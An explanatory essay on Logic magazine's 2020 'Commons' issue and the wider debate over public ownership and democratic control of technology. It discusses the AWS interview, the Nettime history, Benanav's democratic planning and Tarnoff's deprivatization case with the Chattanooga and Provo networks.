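# Logic Magazine's "Commons" Issue (2020) and the Case for Public Ownership and Democratic Control of Technology

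## What is Logic's "Commons" issue, and what does it mean by a commons?

*Logic* is a small American magazine about technology. Its twelfth issue, "Commons," came out in December 2020. A commons was originally land that villagers shared for grazing animals or gathering wood, under their own rules. Writers on the internet later applied the word to free software, Wikipedia and networks that neighbors build themselves. The issue belongs to that tradition, though its editors use the word loosely and never define it.

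### The magazine

Jim Fingal, Christa Hartsock, Ben Tarnoff, Moira Weigel and the art director Xiaowei Wang founded Logic in San Francisco in 2017. The Stanford Daily's *Be shameless* (2021) covers a Stanford event where four of them explained why. They thought most writing about technology either praised it or complained about it, and they wanted long pieces for readers "between the sycophants and the scolding," as Weigel put it. The founders contributed their own money to print the first issue. Nobody worked at the magazine full-time, and the same few people laid out pages, dealt with writers and mailed the copies. Some articles came in through open calls, but others took more effort. When a Harvard law professor left several emails unanswered, Weigel sat in on one of his seminars and asked him for an article in front of the class.

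By February 2021, Logic had published twelve issues, about three a year, each on a single theme. The magazine runs essays alongside interviews with people who work in the tech industry. Some of these workers stay anonymous because they could lose their jobs for talking frankly about their employers. Tarnoff's book arguing for taking the internet out of private hands came out after the "Commons" issue and presents only his own views.

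The magazine relaunched as Logic(s) in 2023, with J. Khadijah Abdurahman as editor in chief. Logic's editors had earlier worked with We Be Imagining, a project Abdurahman founded, on *Issue 15*, a special issue about "abolitionist technologies." Logic(s) comes out twice a year, and on its *Subscribe* page it commits itself to people who build technology around "community rather than profit." The magazine is still short of money. In the announcement for *Issue 23*, the editors report that they have left Columbia University's Incite Institute "by the skin of our teeth," and they ask readers to donate.

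### What is in the issue

The web edition of "Commons" is dated December 20, 2020, nine months into the COVID-19 pandemic. The previous issue, "Care," had dealt with the pandemic directly. Ann Chen, an artist and filmmaker, was writing an article for that issue on how Taiwan used technology against the virus, as Chen explains at the start of archive.tw's *Interview with Logic Magazine* (2020).

There is reasonable evidence that three pieces appeared in the "Commons" issue. The rest of its contents are unconfirmed, so these three can't be assumed to represent the whole issue.

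- Logic's *Inside the Whale* (2020) is an interview with an anonymous cybersecurity engineer at Amazon's cloud computing business. The line at the foot of the web page places it in "Logic(s) issue 12," under the magazine's later name.
- An essay on Nettime, which Logic carries under the heading "Issue 12 / Commons," tells the story of a 1990s mailing list for people who distrusted the commercial internet.
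- Aaron Benanav's essay on how a socialist economy might plan production also circulates as a repost, ZNetwork's *How to Make a Pencil*. Writers who cite it generally give Logic's twelfth issue as the source, which is weaker evidence than the magazine's own label.

The Nettime essay is a good example of the magazine's measured tone. It admires the critics who gathered around Pit Schultz's list while *Wired* magazine was celebrating the new digital economy. They drew on the anti-globalization movement, Italian autonomism and Berlin's squatters, and used the list to experiment with writing together. One of them, the media theorist Richard Barbrook, gave Silicon Valley's optimism a name that stuck, the "Californian Ideology." But the essay doesn't treat the Nettime circle as a model to revive, saying that it "gestured toward a more collective, less commodified alternative—but only vaguely."

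### The editorial statement

The editors introduced the issue in five sentences. De Martin (2020), in *rivista "Logic" (n. 12, "Commons")*, copied them in full to an Italian mailing list eight days after the issue appeared. Their message is less simple than the issue's title suggests.

They begin with "dreams of a common language" that would let any network communicate with any other. That language is a protocol, an agreed set of rules that lets computers exchange data. The Internet Protocol cuts every message into packets and gives each one a header, always in the same format, with the addresses of the sender and receiver. A network that can read the header can pass the packet along, whether it runs on copper, glass or radio. Nobody needs a license to use the format. The internet has therefore always rested on something people share, even as a few companies came to own most of what runs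 on top of it.

The editors then list places to which people have compared the internet: a public square, a mall, a street, a garden, and finally utopia, which they explain as meaning no real place. They do not choose among these comparisons. Squares and streets usually belong to the public, a mall has a private owner who may throw people out, and a garden could belong to anyone.

They then give their subject as "shared standards and protocols," which make possible new forms of "civic life, ownership, aid, and their opposites." Ownership is one of three items in that list, and they don't specify what kind. A city-owned network would be a new form of ownership, but so would a cooperative, or a company that rents out software it used to sell. The word "protocol" may also have two meanings, since Benanav uses it for structured ways for people to reach decisions together, with or without computers.

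In 2020, the obvious meaning of "aid" was mutual aid. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) described groups organizing in every US state to cook, run errands and look after children for neighbors stuck at home. They coordinated through Google Docs, Facebook, Slack and WhatsApp, so this new form of aid ran almost entirely on the property of a few large companies. The help was arguably a commons, but the tools were not, and the neighbors had no say over what happened to their data.

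The editors don't explain "their opposites," but they hint at the meaning when they write that the same standards "differentiate us ever more precisely." The browser cookie is an example. A website stores a short identifying string in the visitor's browser, and the browser sends it back with each later request. Any site can use this open standard for free. It lets a shop remember what is in a customer's basket, but it also lets an advertising company recognize the same person on thousands of sites and build a profile of them. This tracking works so widely because every browser follows the same shared standard. The editors therefore close with the joke that online "you are unique like everybody else."

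The editors' statement makes no demands, including for public ownership. It does not mention the state or claim that sharing is good in itself. Logic's *Issue 13*, which announced the next issue, on distribution, is blunter. It observes that the servers of the cloud "belong to just a handful of companies" and that profits had not spread evenly. *Digital commons* (Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder, 2020), published three days before the Commons issue, defines digital commons as shared resources of information, culture and knowledge that people create and maintain online. It presents the concept as a way to steer toward a fairer economy and "a renewal of democracy." Logic's editors instead offer something to investigate, which fits the Stanford Daily's description of a magazine that prefers asking questions to advancing one worldview.

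The issue has no shared program, but it isn't neutral. Benanav is working out how socialism could function, and the Nettime essay plainly sides with the critics of the market.

### Commons, public ownership, cooperative, democratic control

The editors define none of these words, so the definitions here come from elsewhere. A *commons* is a resource that a group of people shares and governs by its own rules, rather than through a market or a state bureaucracy. The rules matter most, and the best-known argument about commons left them out. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. If ten herders use it, one more cow might earn its owner $1 but do $3 of damage to the grass, which all ten bear equally. The owner bears only $0.30 of the damage and comes out $0.70 ahead, while the group as a whole loses $2. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all add cows until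 the pasture is ruined.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a pasture without rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users had made rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Arrangements like this lasted for centuries.

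Copying a program does not wear it out the way overgrazing wears out a pasture, but somebody still has to maintain it. *Freedom Isn't Free* (Liu, 2018), an essay Logic published two years before "Commons," gives the example of the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the internet relied on for security. Companies everywhere used the code, but too few paid for its upkeep. Liu's larger complaint is that openness was not enough and that the open-source movement suffered "a failure of imagination."

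*Public ownership* means ownership by a government body. A *cooperative* is an enterprise owned by its members, who may be its users or its workers and usually have one vote each. *Democratic control* means that the people a decision affects have a real say in it. The first two terms describe who owns something, while democratic control describes how decisions are made, so it can be missing under any kind of owner.

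A town's broadband network makes the differences easier to see. Keep the cables and the houses the same, and change only who runs it.

| Who runs it | Who owns it | Who decides | Who may end up outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Shareholders | Managers, who answer to the shareholders | Households that cannot pay, and streets that would not repay the cost of a line |
| The city | The municipality | The council, or the board of a city utility | Households that cannot pay, and anyone beyond the service area |
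| Its subscribers, as a cooperative | The members | A board that the members elect, one vote each | Non-members, who have neither service nor vote |
| A volunteer group | The participants, who often own their own equipment | The participants, under rules they have agreed on | Anyone out of range, and people without the time or skill to take part |

Only the volunteer network is clearly a commons in the strict sense. A small cooperative whose members write the rules and attend meetings comes close, but a large one that sells a service to customers who never vote is closer to an ordinary company.

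Several cities run their own networks. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the city's Electric Power Board runs a fiber network known as "the Gig," which a federal grant of $111 million helped pay for, according to an article in Logic. Bristol, Virginia and Lafayette, Louisiana also have public networks. Community Networks, a site that follows such projects, quotes Christopher Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance as saying that these cities had faster and cheaper access than anyone in San Francisco. Mitchell's program there is called the Telecommunications as Commons Initiative, so some advocates do count city-owned networks as commons. That usage may be harmless in a campaign, but it hides a difference that matters for analysis, because Chattanooga residents do not help write the network's rules. They elect the mayor, who appoints the utility's board, and the council, which approves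 the appointments.

Guifi.net in Catalonia is probably the most impressive volunteer network. It started in 2004 and grew to more than 36,000 active nodes, according to 221A's *What is a MESH network?*. In a mesh, each participant's device passes on traffic for the others, so the network grows as people join it. De Filippi and Tréguer (2015), in *Expanding the Internet Commons*, argue that grassroots networks like this can win back some of the autonomy that telecom policy has taken from internet users. These networks take a lot of organizing. 221A also describes two mesh projects in Detroit. Josh Breitbart, one of their funders, thought that the social networks mattered there, not the technology.

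A cooperative's members control it, and they may not include the people who use its service. Striking cable technicians launched People's Choice Communications, which GEO's *Building Worker-Centered Platform Ridesharing* calls the first worker-owned internet provider in the world. In a firm like that, the technicians vote and the subscribers don't. Members do not always agree among themselves either. Tortorici (2026), in *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, studied the Drivers Cooperative, a driver-owned ride-hailing firm in New York City. According to the one-line summary in the Internet Policy Review, "diverging stakeholders" in such cooperatives "can fracture" as they develop the platform.

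Suppose a poor district on the edge of the town has no connection, and a line to it would cost more than its fees would ever bring in. The company will not build the line unless a law requires it to or a subsidy covers the loss. The city can build it with tax money, and people in the district can vote for a council that promises to, although broadband will be one of dozens of issues in the election. The volunteers will probably help if someone in the district agrees to host and maintain an antenna, but they have no obligation to. In the cooperative, the current subscribers decide, and they would pay more each month for a line they do not need. The district's residents have the most at stake but cannot vote, because they need a connection to become members.

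## What does the issue say about private infrastructure and the alternatives to it?

A town can decide who runs its broadband cables, but it has little say over the data centers they connect to. Many of those belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the branch of Amazon that rents out computing power and storage. In *Inside the Whale*, an interview with Logic, an anonymous AWS security engineer speaks frankly about how AWS wins customers and doubts that its office staff will ever change it.

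### How AWS gets customers and keeps them

Amazon started AWS in 2006. Startups signed up first because renting saved them from running their own machines. Big companies followed when they saw how well the startups were doing. They had more money but worried more about security, and according to the engineer, AWS learned to use that worry to sell its services.

AWS's sales pitch relies on spreading the cost of security across many customers. If a first-rate security operation costs $10 million a year, a company with its own data center pays all of it, while a thousand companies sharing one pay $10,000 each. (These figures are made up, but the mechanism is the one the engineer describes.) Prospective customers come to AWS to save money. AWS asks them to describe their current defenses and shows them how far these fall short, so they leave worried about the security of their own data centers.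 AWS also sells Amazon Inspector, a tool that scans customers' servers for mistakes, such as an unused connection left open to intruders.

This is probably the most reliable part of the interview, because security is the engineer's own job and the economics are ordinary. But the engineer leaves out a drawback of scale, which is that a single fault can affect thousands of companies when they all rent from one provider. On October 20, 2025, a failure at AWS's data centers in Virginia knocked Signal, Snapchat and many other services offline for hours.

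Regulation brings AWS more business. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how American hospitals and insurers handle patients' data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Europeans a right to have their data deleted. Companies find it hard to comply on their own, so AWS sells products that help, including a report confirming that a customer's data has been deleted. A law meant to restrain companies that hold personal data can therefore send more of it to the biggest of them. But in the summer of 2020 the EU's top court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that had let American firms receive Europeans' data, and the engineer says this made business harder for AWS. Amazon then put Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board, which alarmed its European partners.

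Customers tend to stay with AWS, which the engineer says makes it "easy to migrate and difficult to leave." To help customers migrate, AWS had a truck full of hard drives, called Snowmobile, that would drive to a customer's data center with an armed guard and collect the data. The engineer doesn't explain why leaving is hard, but fees are part of it. AWS charged nothing for data coming in and several cents a gigabyte for data going out. At 5 cents, a company with a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would owe $50,000 to move its files out. In 2024, however, AWS said it would waive the fee for customers who leave altogether, and from January 2027 the EU's Data Act forbids charges for switching. Software is the bigger problem, because a company that has built its programs around AWS's own database and security services has to rewrite them before they will run anywhere else.

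The engineer says AWS earns about 70 percent of Amazon's operating profit. Amazon reported a lower share, 63 percent in 2019 and 59 percent in 2020, but AWS brought in only about an eighth of the company's sales. Amazon can use that profit to run another division at a loss until it has captured a market. A competitor such as Walmart has to match the low prices without a cloud business to pay for them, and it can't do so indefinitely. The engineer gives Prime Video as an example of a subsidized division, but outsiders can't check this because Amazon doesn't publish the service's profit or loss.

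In its introduction to the interview, Logic puts AWS at nearly half of the "public cloud" in 2020, where "public" means open to any paying customer, not publicly owned. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, had AWS at about a third that year because it counts a wider range of services. By mid-2025, Synergy estimated the shares at 30 percent for AWS, 20 percent for Microsoft and 13 percent for Google. Unhappy customers can switch providers, but usually to another very large company.

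The engineer calls the idea that the people who build all this could change it from the inside "ludicrous." The engineer estimates that fewer than 2,000 of the roughly 80,000 office staff, or 2.5 percent, have taken part in discussions about organizing. Most of the staff just want to do their work and go home. Seattle has fewer rival employers than Silicon Valley, more of the staff have families to support, and Amazon's internal messaging tools are so poor that like-minded colleagues struggle to find each other. In April 2020 the company fired two office workers who had helped lead a climate campaign. The engineer thinks any change will come from warehouse workers, factory workers in China and people doing piecework on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

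The estimate of 2,000 looks low. In 2019 more than 8,000 Amazon employees signed a public letter asking Jeff Bezos for a climate plan. That September, the day before a planned walkout, the company promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. Signing a letter involves less than organizing does. Still, the engineer signed none of the letters and may not have been well placed to make the estimate. The prediction about warehouses has been more accurate. In April 2022 workers on Staten Island voted to form the first union at an Amazon warehouse in the United States, though Amazon contested the result.

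The interview relies on one unnamed engineer, who can't speak for a company of a million people, and some of it is hearsay, such as a rumor that Amazon wanted to buy up post offices. The part about security is the most convincing, and it poses a problem for anyone who hopes to replace AWS with something small. A government or a very large cooperative of customer companies could also spread the fixed cost of security over many users, but a few neighbors with a server could not. Public ownership wouldn't make leaving any easier if the public cloud ran on special software of its own. The engineer doesn't propose any alternative.

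### Public networks in Europe

*Specter in the Machine* (Malmgren, 2020), the issue's essay on the Nettime mailing list, describes two alternatives that had already existed. In the 1980s France rolled out Minitel, an online service that ran over its nationalized phone lines, and gave the terminals away. At its peak Minitel had 25 million users in a country of 60 million. Amsterdam's Digital City, which grew out of pirate radio in the 1990s, gave anyone a free account with email, internet access and a homepage, and put terminals in public places. Its designers laid it out like a town, with a post office for mail, public squares for government services and shops that companies could rent.

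Malmgren uses these networks to explain why European hackers were less taken with Silicon Valley than American hackers were. Many of the Europeans had first encountered computer networks as a public service. Minitel is also good evidence that a publicly owned network can reach a mass audience. But neither network does much to support the case for democratic control. The French telephone administration ran Minitel, and its users had no vote. The Digital City's directors turned it into a private company around 2000, and its users, who had no share in the ownership, couldn't stop them.

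Nettime's members tended to favor publicly owned infrastructure but never produced a plan for it. The list grew to thousands of subscribers and had no moderator until around the turn of the millennium, when it accepted light moderation because a few members were disrupting it. Anyone could answer or extend anyone else's text, which suited criticism better than making decisions. Malmgren quotes the media theorist McKenzie Wark, who thought the group had only "a negative consensus" that somebody should come up with a theory to oppose Silicon Valley's. When Richard Barbrook argued in 1999 that ordinary internet users were already building communism by giving things away online, other members ridiculed the essay, one of them by promising a workers' paradise in which nobody would have to change a single setting. Malmgren blames the lack of a plan on an aversion to firm commitments.

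No confirmed piece in the issue is about cooperatives or mutual aid. Malmgren comes closest by mentioning the "Digital Democracy Manifesto" that Barbrook coordinated in 2016 for Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of Britain's Labour Party. The manifesto proposed state support for cooperatively owned platforms, open-source software and public broadband.

### Planning without a single measure

Nettime never worked out how a large group of people who disagree can make decisions together. Aaron Benanav's *How to Make a Pencil* is about the same problem at the scale of a whole economy. The essay appears to belong to "Commons," because a January 2021 post on a socialist web forum linked to it at an address in the "Commons" section of Logic's site.

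Benanav begins with the socialist calculation debate, an argument over whether an economy can work without market prices. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started it in 1920. Lütticken (2023), in *Plan and Council*, dates the debate from the 1920s to the 1940s and attributes its return to digital platforms and big data. In Benanav's example, as it appears on ZNetwork, a pencil factory can buy graphite A at 35 cents a pound or graphite B at 37 cents. If either will do, the manager buys A, without needing to know about mines or who else wants graphite. Fine tropical hardwood would also make a good pencil, but cedar is cheaper, so the manager leaves the hardwood for other uses. Mises thought that without markets in graphite and wood there would be no such prices, so planners couldn't tell an economical method from a wasteful one.

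In the 1930s and 1940s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. A planner might price graphite at 35 cents, then raise the price to 37 if graphite ran short or lower it to 33 if it piled up. Lange later thought that computers could do this better than people. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski go further, arguing in *The People's Republic of Walmart* that Walmart and Amazon already plan with software that socialists could adapt. Benanav rejects the comparison because these companies mostly distribute goods, and the firms that make the pencils they sell still choose their graphite by its market price.

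His main objection, though, is that Lange and Lerner accepted Mises's idea that a good decision means finding the cheapest option. The Viennese philosopher Otto Neurath rejected this idea. Pencil making affects the workers, the town and the forest as well as the budget, and Neurath denied that all of these effects could be reduced to one unit. Planners can make one index for safety and another for sustainability, but to combine them, someone must decide how much safety a hectare of forest is worth. In 1925 Neurath proposed that experts work out a few contrasting plans, which people would then compare directly, discuss and vote on.

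Benanav thinks a single vote for the whole society is not enough, because it leaves open how each industry and workplace would carry out the result. He wants many decision protocols, which might be votes, auctions or even games with agreed rules. Algorithms would support them by discarding options that are redundant or plainly worse, and by applying routine rules so that people don't have to meet about everything. Associations of producers or consumers would make most decisions, and only the people involved in or affected by a decision would take part.

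### An illustration with 100 units of energy

Benanav imagines people weighing the energy they need for their homes and workplaces against sustainability and fairness to later generations, but he gives no figures. A simpler choice, how to divide energy between homes and workplaces, is enough to show how his proposal might work. Suppose a region has settled on 100 units of energy for the winter, and its planners propose four ways to divide them.

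| Plan | Units for homes | Units for factories | Average indoor temperature | Share of planned goods made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 20°C | 70% |
| B | 50 | 50 | 18°C | 88% |
| C | 40 | 60 | 16°C | 100% |
| D | 50 | 50, on older machines | 18°C | 75% |

An algorithm can rule out plan D because plan B keeps homes just as warm and produces more goods. To choose among the others, it needs a number for how many percentage points of output one degree of warmth is worth. Plan A scores highest if that number is 10, B if it is 7, and C if it is 5. Whoever enters the number is therefore choosing the plan, even though the calculation looks objective.

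Under Benanav's proposal, associations of residents and factory workers would compare plans A, B and C themselves. Tenants from drafty buildings might point out that an average of 18 degrees means 14 in their bedrooms. Someone might then suggest an option that wasn't on the list, such as plan B with extra energy for those buildings. Benanav fears that an optimizing program would discard this kind of information.

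A second protocol would divide the factories' 50 units. Benanav borrows an idea from the economist Daniel Saros, who would give associations points to bid with. Pencil makers who can put off some work until spring would bid less and leave more power for a bakery that can't. A standing rule for emergencies could have the factories give up 5 units in a severe frost without a meeting. Later the associations would review the results and change the rules if they wanted to.

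It is harder to decide who should take part in these decisions. The factories' customers also have a stake in what gets made, and some of them live far away. If every customer has a vote, distant customers may outvote the tenants and leave them without heating, but local people voting alone may choose to keep warm even if that harms the customers. Benanav would limit each decision to the people it involves or affects, but he doesn't explain how to determine who those people are.

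### Hayek's objection

Friedrich Hayek, a student of Mises, would have asked where the numbers in the table came from. The foreman of the pencil factory might know that one kiln can cool overnight without spoiling anything. No planner knows this, and the foreman may never have had a reason to write it down. When energy becomes more expensive, the foreman turns off the kiln to save money, and nobody else has to learn why. Thousands of other people make similar small adjustments, and the market price reflects them all. If a board instead asks the factories how much output they would lose with only 40 units, their managers have good reason to exaggerate.

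Benanav concedes to Hayek that an economy isn't a set of equations to be solved, and that people with practical experience have to take part in its decisions. But he asks which people should take part. In a capitalist firm the managers decide, and they can move a factory somewhere with cheaper labor without answering to the town it leaves. A foreman's knowledge of a kiln is surely at least as good a reason to give the foreman a say as it is to leave everything to the owner.

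Benanav's proposal explains who makes decisions better than it explains how knowledge is shared. The pencil makers may know their own kiln, but the other associations still have to believe them. Points help, because an association that bids too much on energy will have less left for graphite. But then the bids work much like prices. Benanav has brought back a kind of market for everyday decisions, with meetings to correct it. That may well be sensible, but it is less of a break with Mises than he claims. He also accepts that some set of rules must tie all the protocols together, but he doesn't supply it.

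Logic had published a real case of rationing in its previous issue, "Care." *Inside the Paradise Bubble* (Chen, 2020) describes how Taiwan distributed face masks early in the pandemic. The government held prices down and let each adult buy two masks a week, but people stood in line at shops that then ran out. Howard Wu, a programmer in the volunteer group g0v, used reports from the public to make an online map of which shops had masks. It had about 550,000 visits in six hours. The government then moved sales to pharmacies and released their stock figures, updated every 30 seconds. Volunteers used these figures to build many more maps and apps, which officials used to adjust shipments. Scattered knowledge did reach the people who needed it, without a rise in price. But this was an easy case, because everybody wanted the same product for the same purpose. Chen also credits Taiwan's success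 against the virus more to its health system and public institutions than to technology.

### Benanav's later design

Benanav (2025) returned to the subject at much greater length in *Más allá del capitalismo*, the Spanish edition of an essay for the socialist journal New Left Review, and a second part followed. Gareth Dale, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, treats Benanav's "associational socialism" as part of a wider revival of Neurath. In the newer design, Investment Boards allocate resources according to social priorities, and firms compete with one another. The firms keep their accounts in points, have real budget limits and can go into receivership. A Free Sector outside this system lets people develop ideas, movements and institutions without having to justify them first. The budget limits fix a weakness in the pencil essay, because a firm now faces consequences for wasting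 graphite.

They also expose Benanav to criticism from the left. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, says the design has too much capitalism in it. He argues that firms under such budgets will pursue care and sustainability the way they pursue efficiency, by counting costs. Hayek's followers would presumably object that the boards overrule prices too often. Benanav can't satisfy both, but by including competing firms he seems to take the economists' worry more seriously than he did in 2020.

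Morozov also objects to the distance between the people who form values and the people who live with them. Values mostly start in the Free Sector, boards turn them into criteria, and firms carry them out. His example is a board that orders AI systems to be fair, respect privacy and use little energy. Even if the result were admirable, people would still feel that someone had designed it "over our heads." Benanav answers that societies revise their values as they see the results of what they do. Morozov finds the same claim in the New Left Review essays, but no mechanism for it and no strategy for winning support. He suspects most people would choose colonizing Mars over endless meetings about a shrinking pie.

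The complaint about meetings is the hardest to answer. The energy example already needed one procedure to choose a plan, another to divide the factories' share, and a review afterward, and a real economy requires millions of such choices. Benanav relies on algorithms to limit the number of meetings. But the associations no longer make the choices they leave to algorithms, and he doesn't say in the pencil essay how many they could hand over before the planning stopped being democratic.

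## What is Ben Tarnoff's case for deprivatizing the internet, and does it hold?

Benanav wants to change decision-making across a whole economy, while Ben Tarnoff, one of Logic's founders, focuses on the internet. In *Internet for the People* (2022), he argues that "the internet is broken because the internet is a business." His remedy is deprivatization, which means reducing the role of private ownership and profit in the internet. His case is much stronger for cables than for social media, because cities have run broadband networks for years but nobody has yet run a large social network as a public service.

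### The book and the "Commons" issue

Tarnoff and some shared imagery connect the book to the issue. *Who Owns the Internet?*, a friendly review in The Nation, describes him as a cofounder and editor of Logic. (Evan Malmgren wrote both the review and the Nettime essay in "Commons," so the praise comes from within the magazine's circle.) Tarnoff defines the internet as a language and calls the big platforms "online malls," a comparison he takes from the scholar Jathan Sadowski. Both images also appear in the editors' statement. But no passage is known to appear in both the book and the issue, and Tarnoff wrote neither of the issue's two confirmed essays. Unlike the editors, he makes many demands.

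In *Internet for the People with Ben Tarnoff* (2022), a Money on the Left podcast interview, Ben Tarnoff rejects the story that the word "commons" suggests, in which companies fenced off an internet that had once been shared. When English landowners enclosed a pasture, the villagers could in principle have torn down the fence and had their pasture back. The companies that took over the internet started with a small, awkward network for academics and built most of what people use today. Tarnoff concludes that there is no earlier internet to go back to, so a better one has to be invented.

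### How a public network became private

In the mid-1970s, researchers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote the first version of the Internet Protocol. The Pentagon wanted a soldier with a small computer in a jeep to be able to use a mainframe in Virginia. In November 1977, the researchers sent data from California to Europe and back by radio, satellite and cable, and it arrived intact. Tarnoff argues that no company would have paid for decades of such work with nothing to sell at the end. DARPA also made its contractors share their source code, so each laboratory could improve on the others' work.

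By the early 1990s the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, ran the internet's main backbone, NSFNET. It had always planned to hand the job to private companies, and it moved faster when the web brought in more users than the network could carry. In April 1995 it shut NSFNET down, and private carriers took over without paying compensation or accepting any conditions. Five telecom companies ended up controlling the backbone, according to *Another Internet Is Possible* (Bleyer-Simon, 2022).

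Tarnoff calls this plunder, which is a little too strong. Maia explains in *Book Review* that the carriers already owned the lines and leased them to the government. The government gave up its role in running the network and let companies profit from technology that had cost the public billions, but it did not give away the cables. Still, the carriers wanted the business, so the government could have asked for something in return.

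In 1994, Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii proposed a bill to set aside as much as a fifth of the telecom companies' network capacity for libraries, schools and nonprofits. These groups would have used it for free and received money to produce material for the public. The bill was modeled on public broadcasting, for which the government sets aside part of the radio spectrum. The industry opposed the bill, and it failed. Tarnoff blames the lack of a social movement behind it, since few people yet knew what the internet was.

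The carriers made money by selling access. Companies took longer to profit from what people did online, and most that tried in the 1990s lost money. eBay was an exception, because its users wrote the listings and rated one another, and each new user made the site more useful to the rest. When some users began praising their friends and organizing mobs to post hostile reviews of their enemies, eBay had to write rules and enforce them. Google, Facebook and Uber later combined the same methods with mass data collection.

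Tarnoff explains the change with a distinction from Marx. A subsistence farmer who starts working for wages may at first plow the same field in the same way. Later the owner brings in machines and reorganizes the farm around profit. In 1995 the internet had new owners but still worked like a research network, and the platforms took another decade or so to rebuild it.

### Did privatization cause the harm?

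Tarnoff begins with access. Four companies control 76 percent of the American market for internet service, according to a review of his book in Chicago Review. In 2018 Microsoft researchers found that 162 million Americans, about half the country, were not using the internet at broadband speeds. That figure includes people who could have bought a faster connection but didn't.

He also points out that Americans pay more for broadband than Europeans and Asians do. But private companies sell most of the broadband in those places too, and France got cheap service partly by making its former state monopoly rent its lines to competitors. High American prices may therefore reflect weak regulation as much as private ownership. Rural access is better evidence for Tarnoff, because the competition that lowers prices elsewhere does little for villages that no company wants to serve. Bleyer-Simon cites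 a 2021 European Commission estimate that 60 percent of rural households in the EU had high-speed access, compared with 86 percent of all households.

Tarnoff's main charge against platforms is that they increase inequality. In RevDem's *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?* (2022), he cites Uber, whose software presses drivers to work harder for close to poverty wages, and Facebook, which he says has helped the political right spread propaganda. Facebook earns more when people spend more time on it, so it designed its software to favor posts that provoke a reaction. But Tarnoff rejects the idea that Facebook controls minds, doubts that targeted advertising works as well as its sellers claim, and treats the internet as only one cause of radicalization. His caution makes the account more believable, but also makes it harder to know how much a change of ownership would help.

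Tarnoff also objects that executives and investors make the decisions and users have no say, which would still be true if the platforms became harmless. But Minitel's users had no say either, so this complaint supports democratic control more than public ownership.

### What he would do about the network

To deprivatize the internet's cables, Tarnoff wants more community networks, which are broadband networks owned by a city or by their users. He said in 2022 that they served more than 900 American communities. Without shareholders to pay, they can prioritize connecting everyone. He particularly admires the Equitable Internet Initiative in Detroit, which trains residents as "digital stewards." They install wireless dishes, set up routers and help older neighbors get online. They also learn to organize their neighborhoods.

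Donations pay for the Detroit project, but they would not be enough for a whole country. According to Bleyer-Simon, Tarnoff suggests three other sources of money: higher fees for richer households, a tax on Alphabet and Meta, and a tax on the large broadband companies. Tarnoff also accepts that local networks are not enough, because somebody has to carry data between them.

### Chattanooga and Provo

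The best-known community network is in Chattanooga, where the city's Electric Power Board (EPB) began offering gigabit speeds to every home in 2010. Malmgren (2017), in *The New Sewer Socialists*, an article for Logic's "Justice" issue, put the cost at $330 million. A federal grant covered about a third of that. By 2017, 57 percent of potential customers had signed up, which gave EPB a larger share than its four private competitors combined. Subscribers' fees covered the running costs without tax money. The fiber also lets EPB detect faults in the power grid and route electricity around them. EPB estimates that this has halved the time customers spend without power and saves the city about $50 million a year.

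Some of the other numbers are less certain. Malmgren cites a study that valued the network at up to $67 million a year in revenue and savings. That revenue is counted before expenses, and much of the savings goes to businesses that avoid power cuts rather than to EPB, so the figure doesn't show that the network would pay for itself in five years. Malmgren also reports as many as 5,200 new jobs and $1.3 billion in benefits over five years, which were the top of the economist Bento Lobo's range. The low end was 2,800 jobs and $865 million. In 2025 Lobo put the benefits at $5.3 billion over fifteen years. All such totals depend on a guess about how Chattanooga would have done without the fiber. The 57 percent is stronger evidence, since the customers had other companies to choose from.

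EPB offered a cheaper plan to families whose children qualified for subsidized school lunches, but a Tennessee law on municipal networks kept it from charging less than $26.99 a month. Comcast and AT&T then introduced plans for poor households at around $10. A poor family could pay less to a private company, though probably only because the public one had forced prices down. Since 2020, EPB and the county's schools have also provided free connections to students from low-income families.

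EPB wanted to sell service to people just outside its territory, in a state where one in eight residents had no access to broadband. Tennessee law didn't allow it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) overrode the law in 2015, but a federal appeals court ruled the next year that the FCC had no power to do so. Malmgren credits AT&T's lawyers with the victory, although it was the state that sued. More than 20 states had laws limiting public broadband in 2017. Colorado repealed its restrictions in 2023 and Minnesota followed in 2024. The comparison site BroadbandNow counted 16 such states in 2025, including Tennessee. (People count these laws differently, so the real decline may be smaller.)

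Provo, Utah, spent $39 million on a city network that failed. Google bought it in 2013 for one dollar, and residents went on paying off the debt through their utility bills. Malmgren blames mismanagement. State law also hurt the network by barring the city from selling service directly to households, which left it dependent on private retailers. Malmgren adds that private companies benefit when public networks fail, which is true but does not make up for what Provo's residents lost.

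The two cities had very different starting points. Chattanooga already had an electric utility with poles, customers and a billing system, and it got a large grant. A city with none of these would take a much bigger risk.

### Cost, surveillance and low turnout

Provo was not unusual. In 2017 Christopher Yoo and Timothy Pfenninger of the University of Pennsylvania examined 20 city fiber projects and found that 11 were losing cash. Only two were on course to repay their debts within the expected life of the fiber. Supporters of public networks replied that the figures covered 2010 to 2014, when many of the projects were in their expensive early years. That is a reasonable defense of some of the projects, but it doesn't show that Chattanooga is typical.

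Tarnoff answers, in Maia's summary, that the public already pays for private networks through subsidies and gets poor service in return. In 2017, for example, Tennessee passed what Malmgren describes as a $45 million tax break for private telecom companies, more than the cost of Provo's entire network. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks private broadband is free to taxpayers, but it doesn't help a city decide whether it can afford to build a network.

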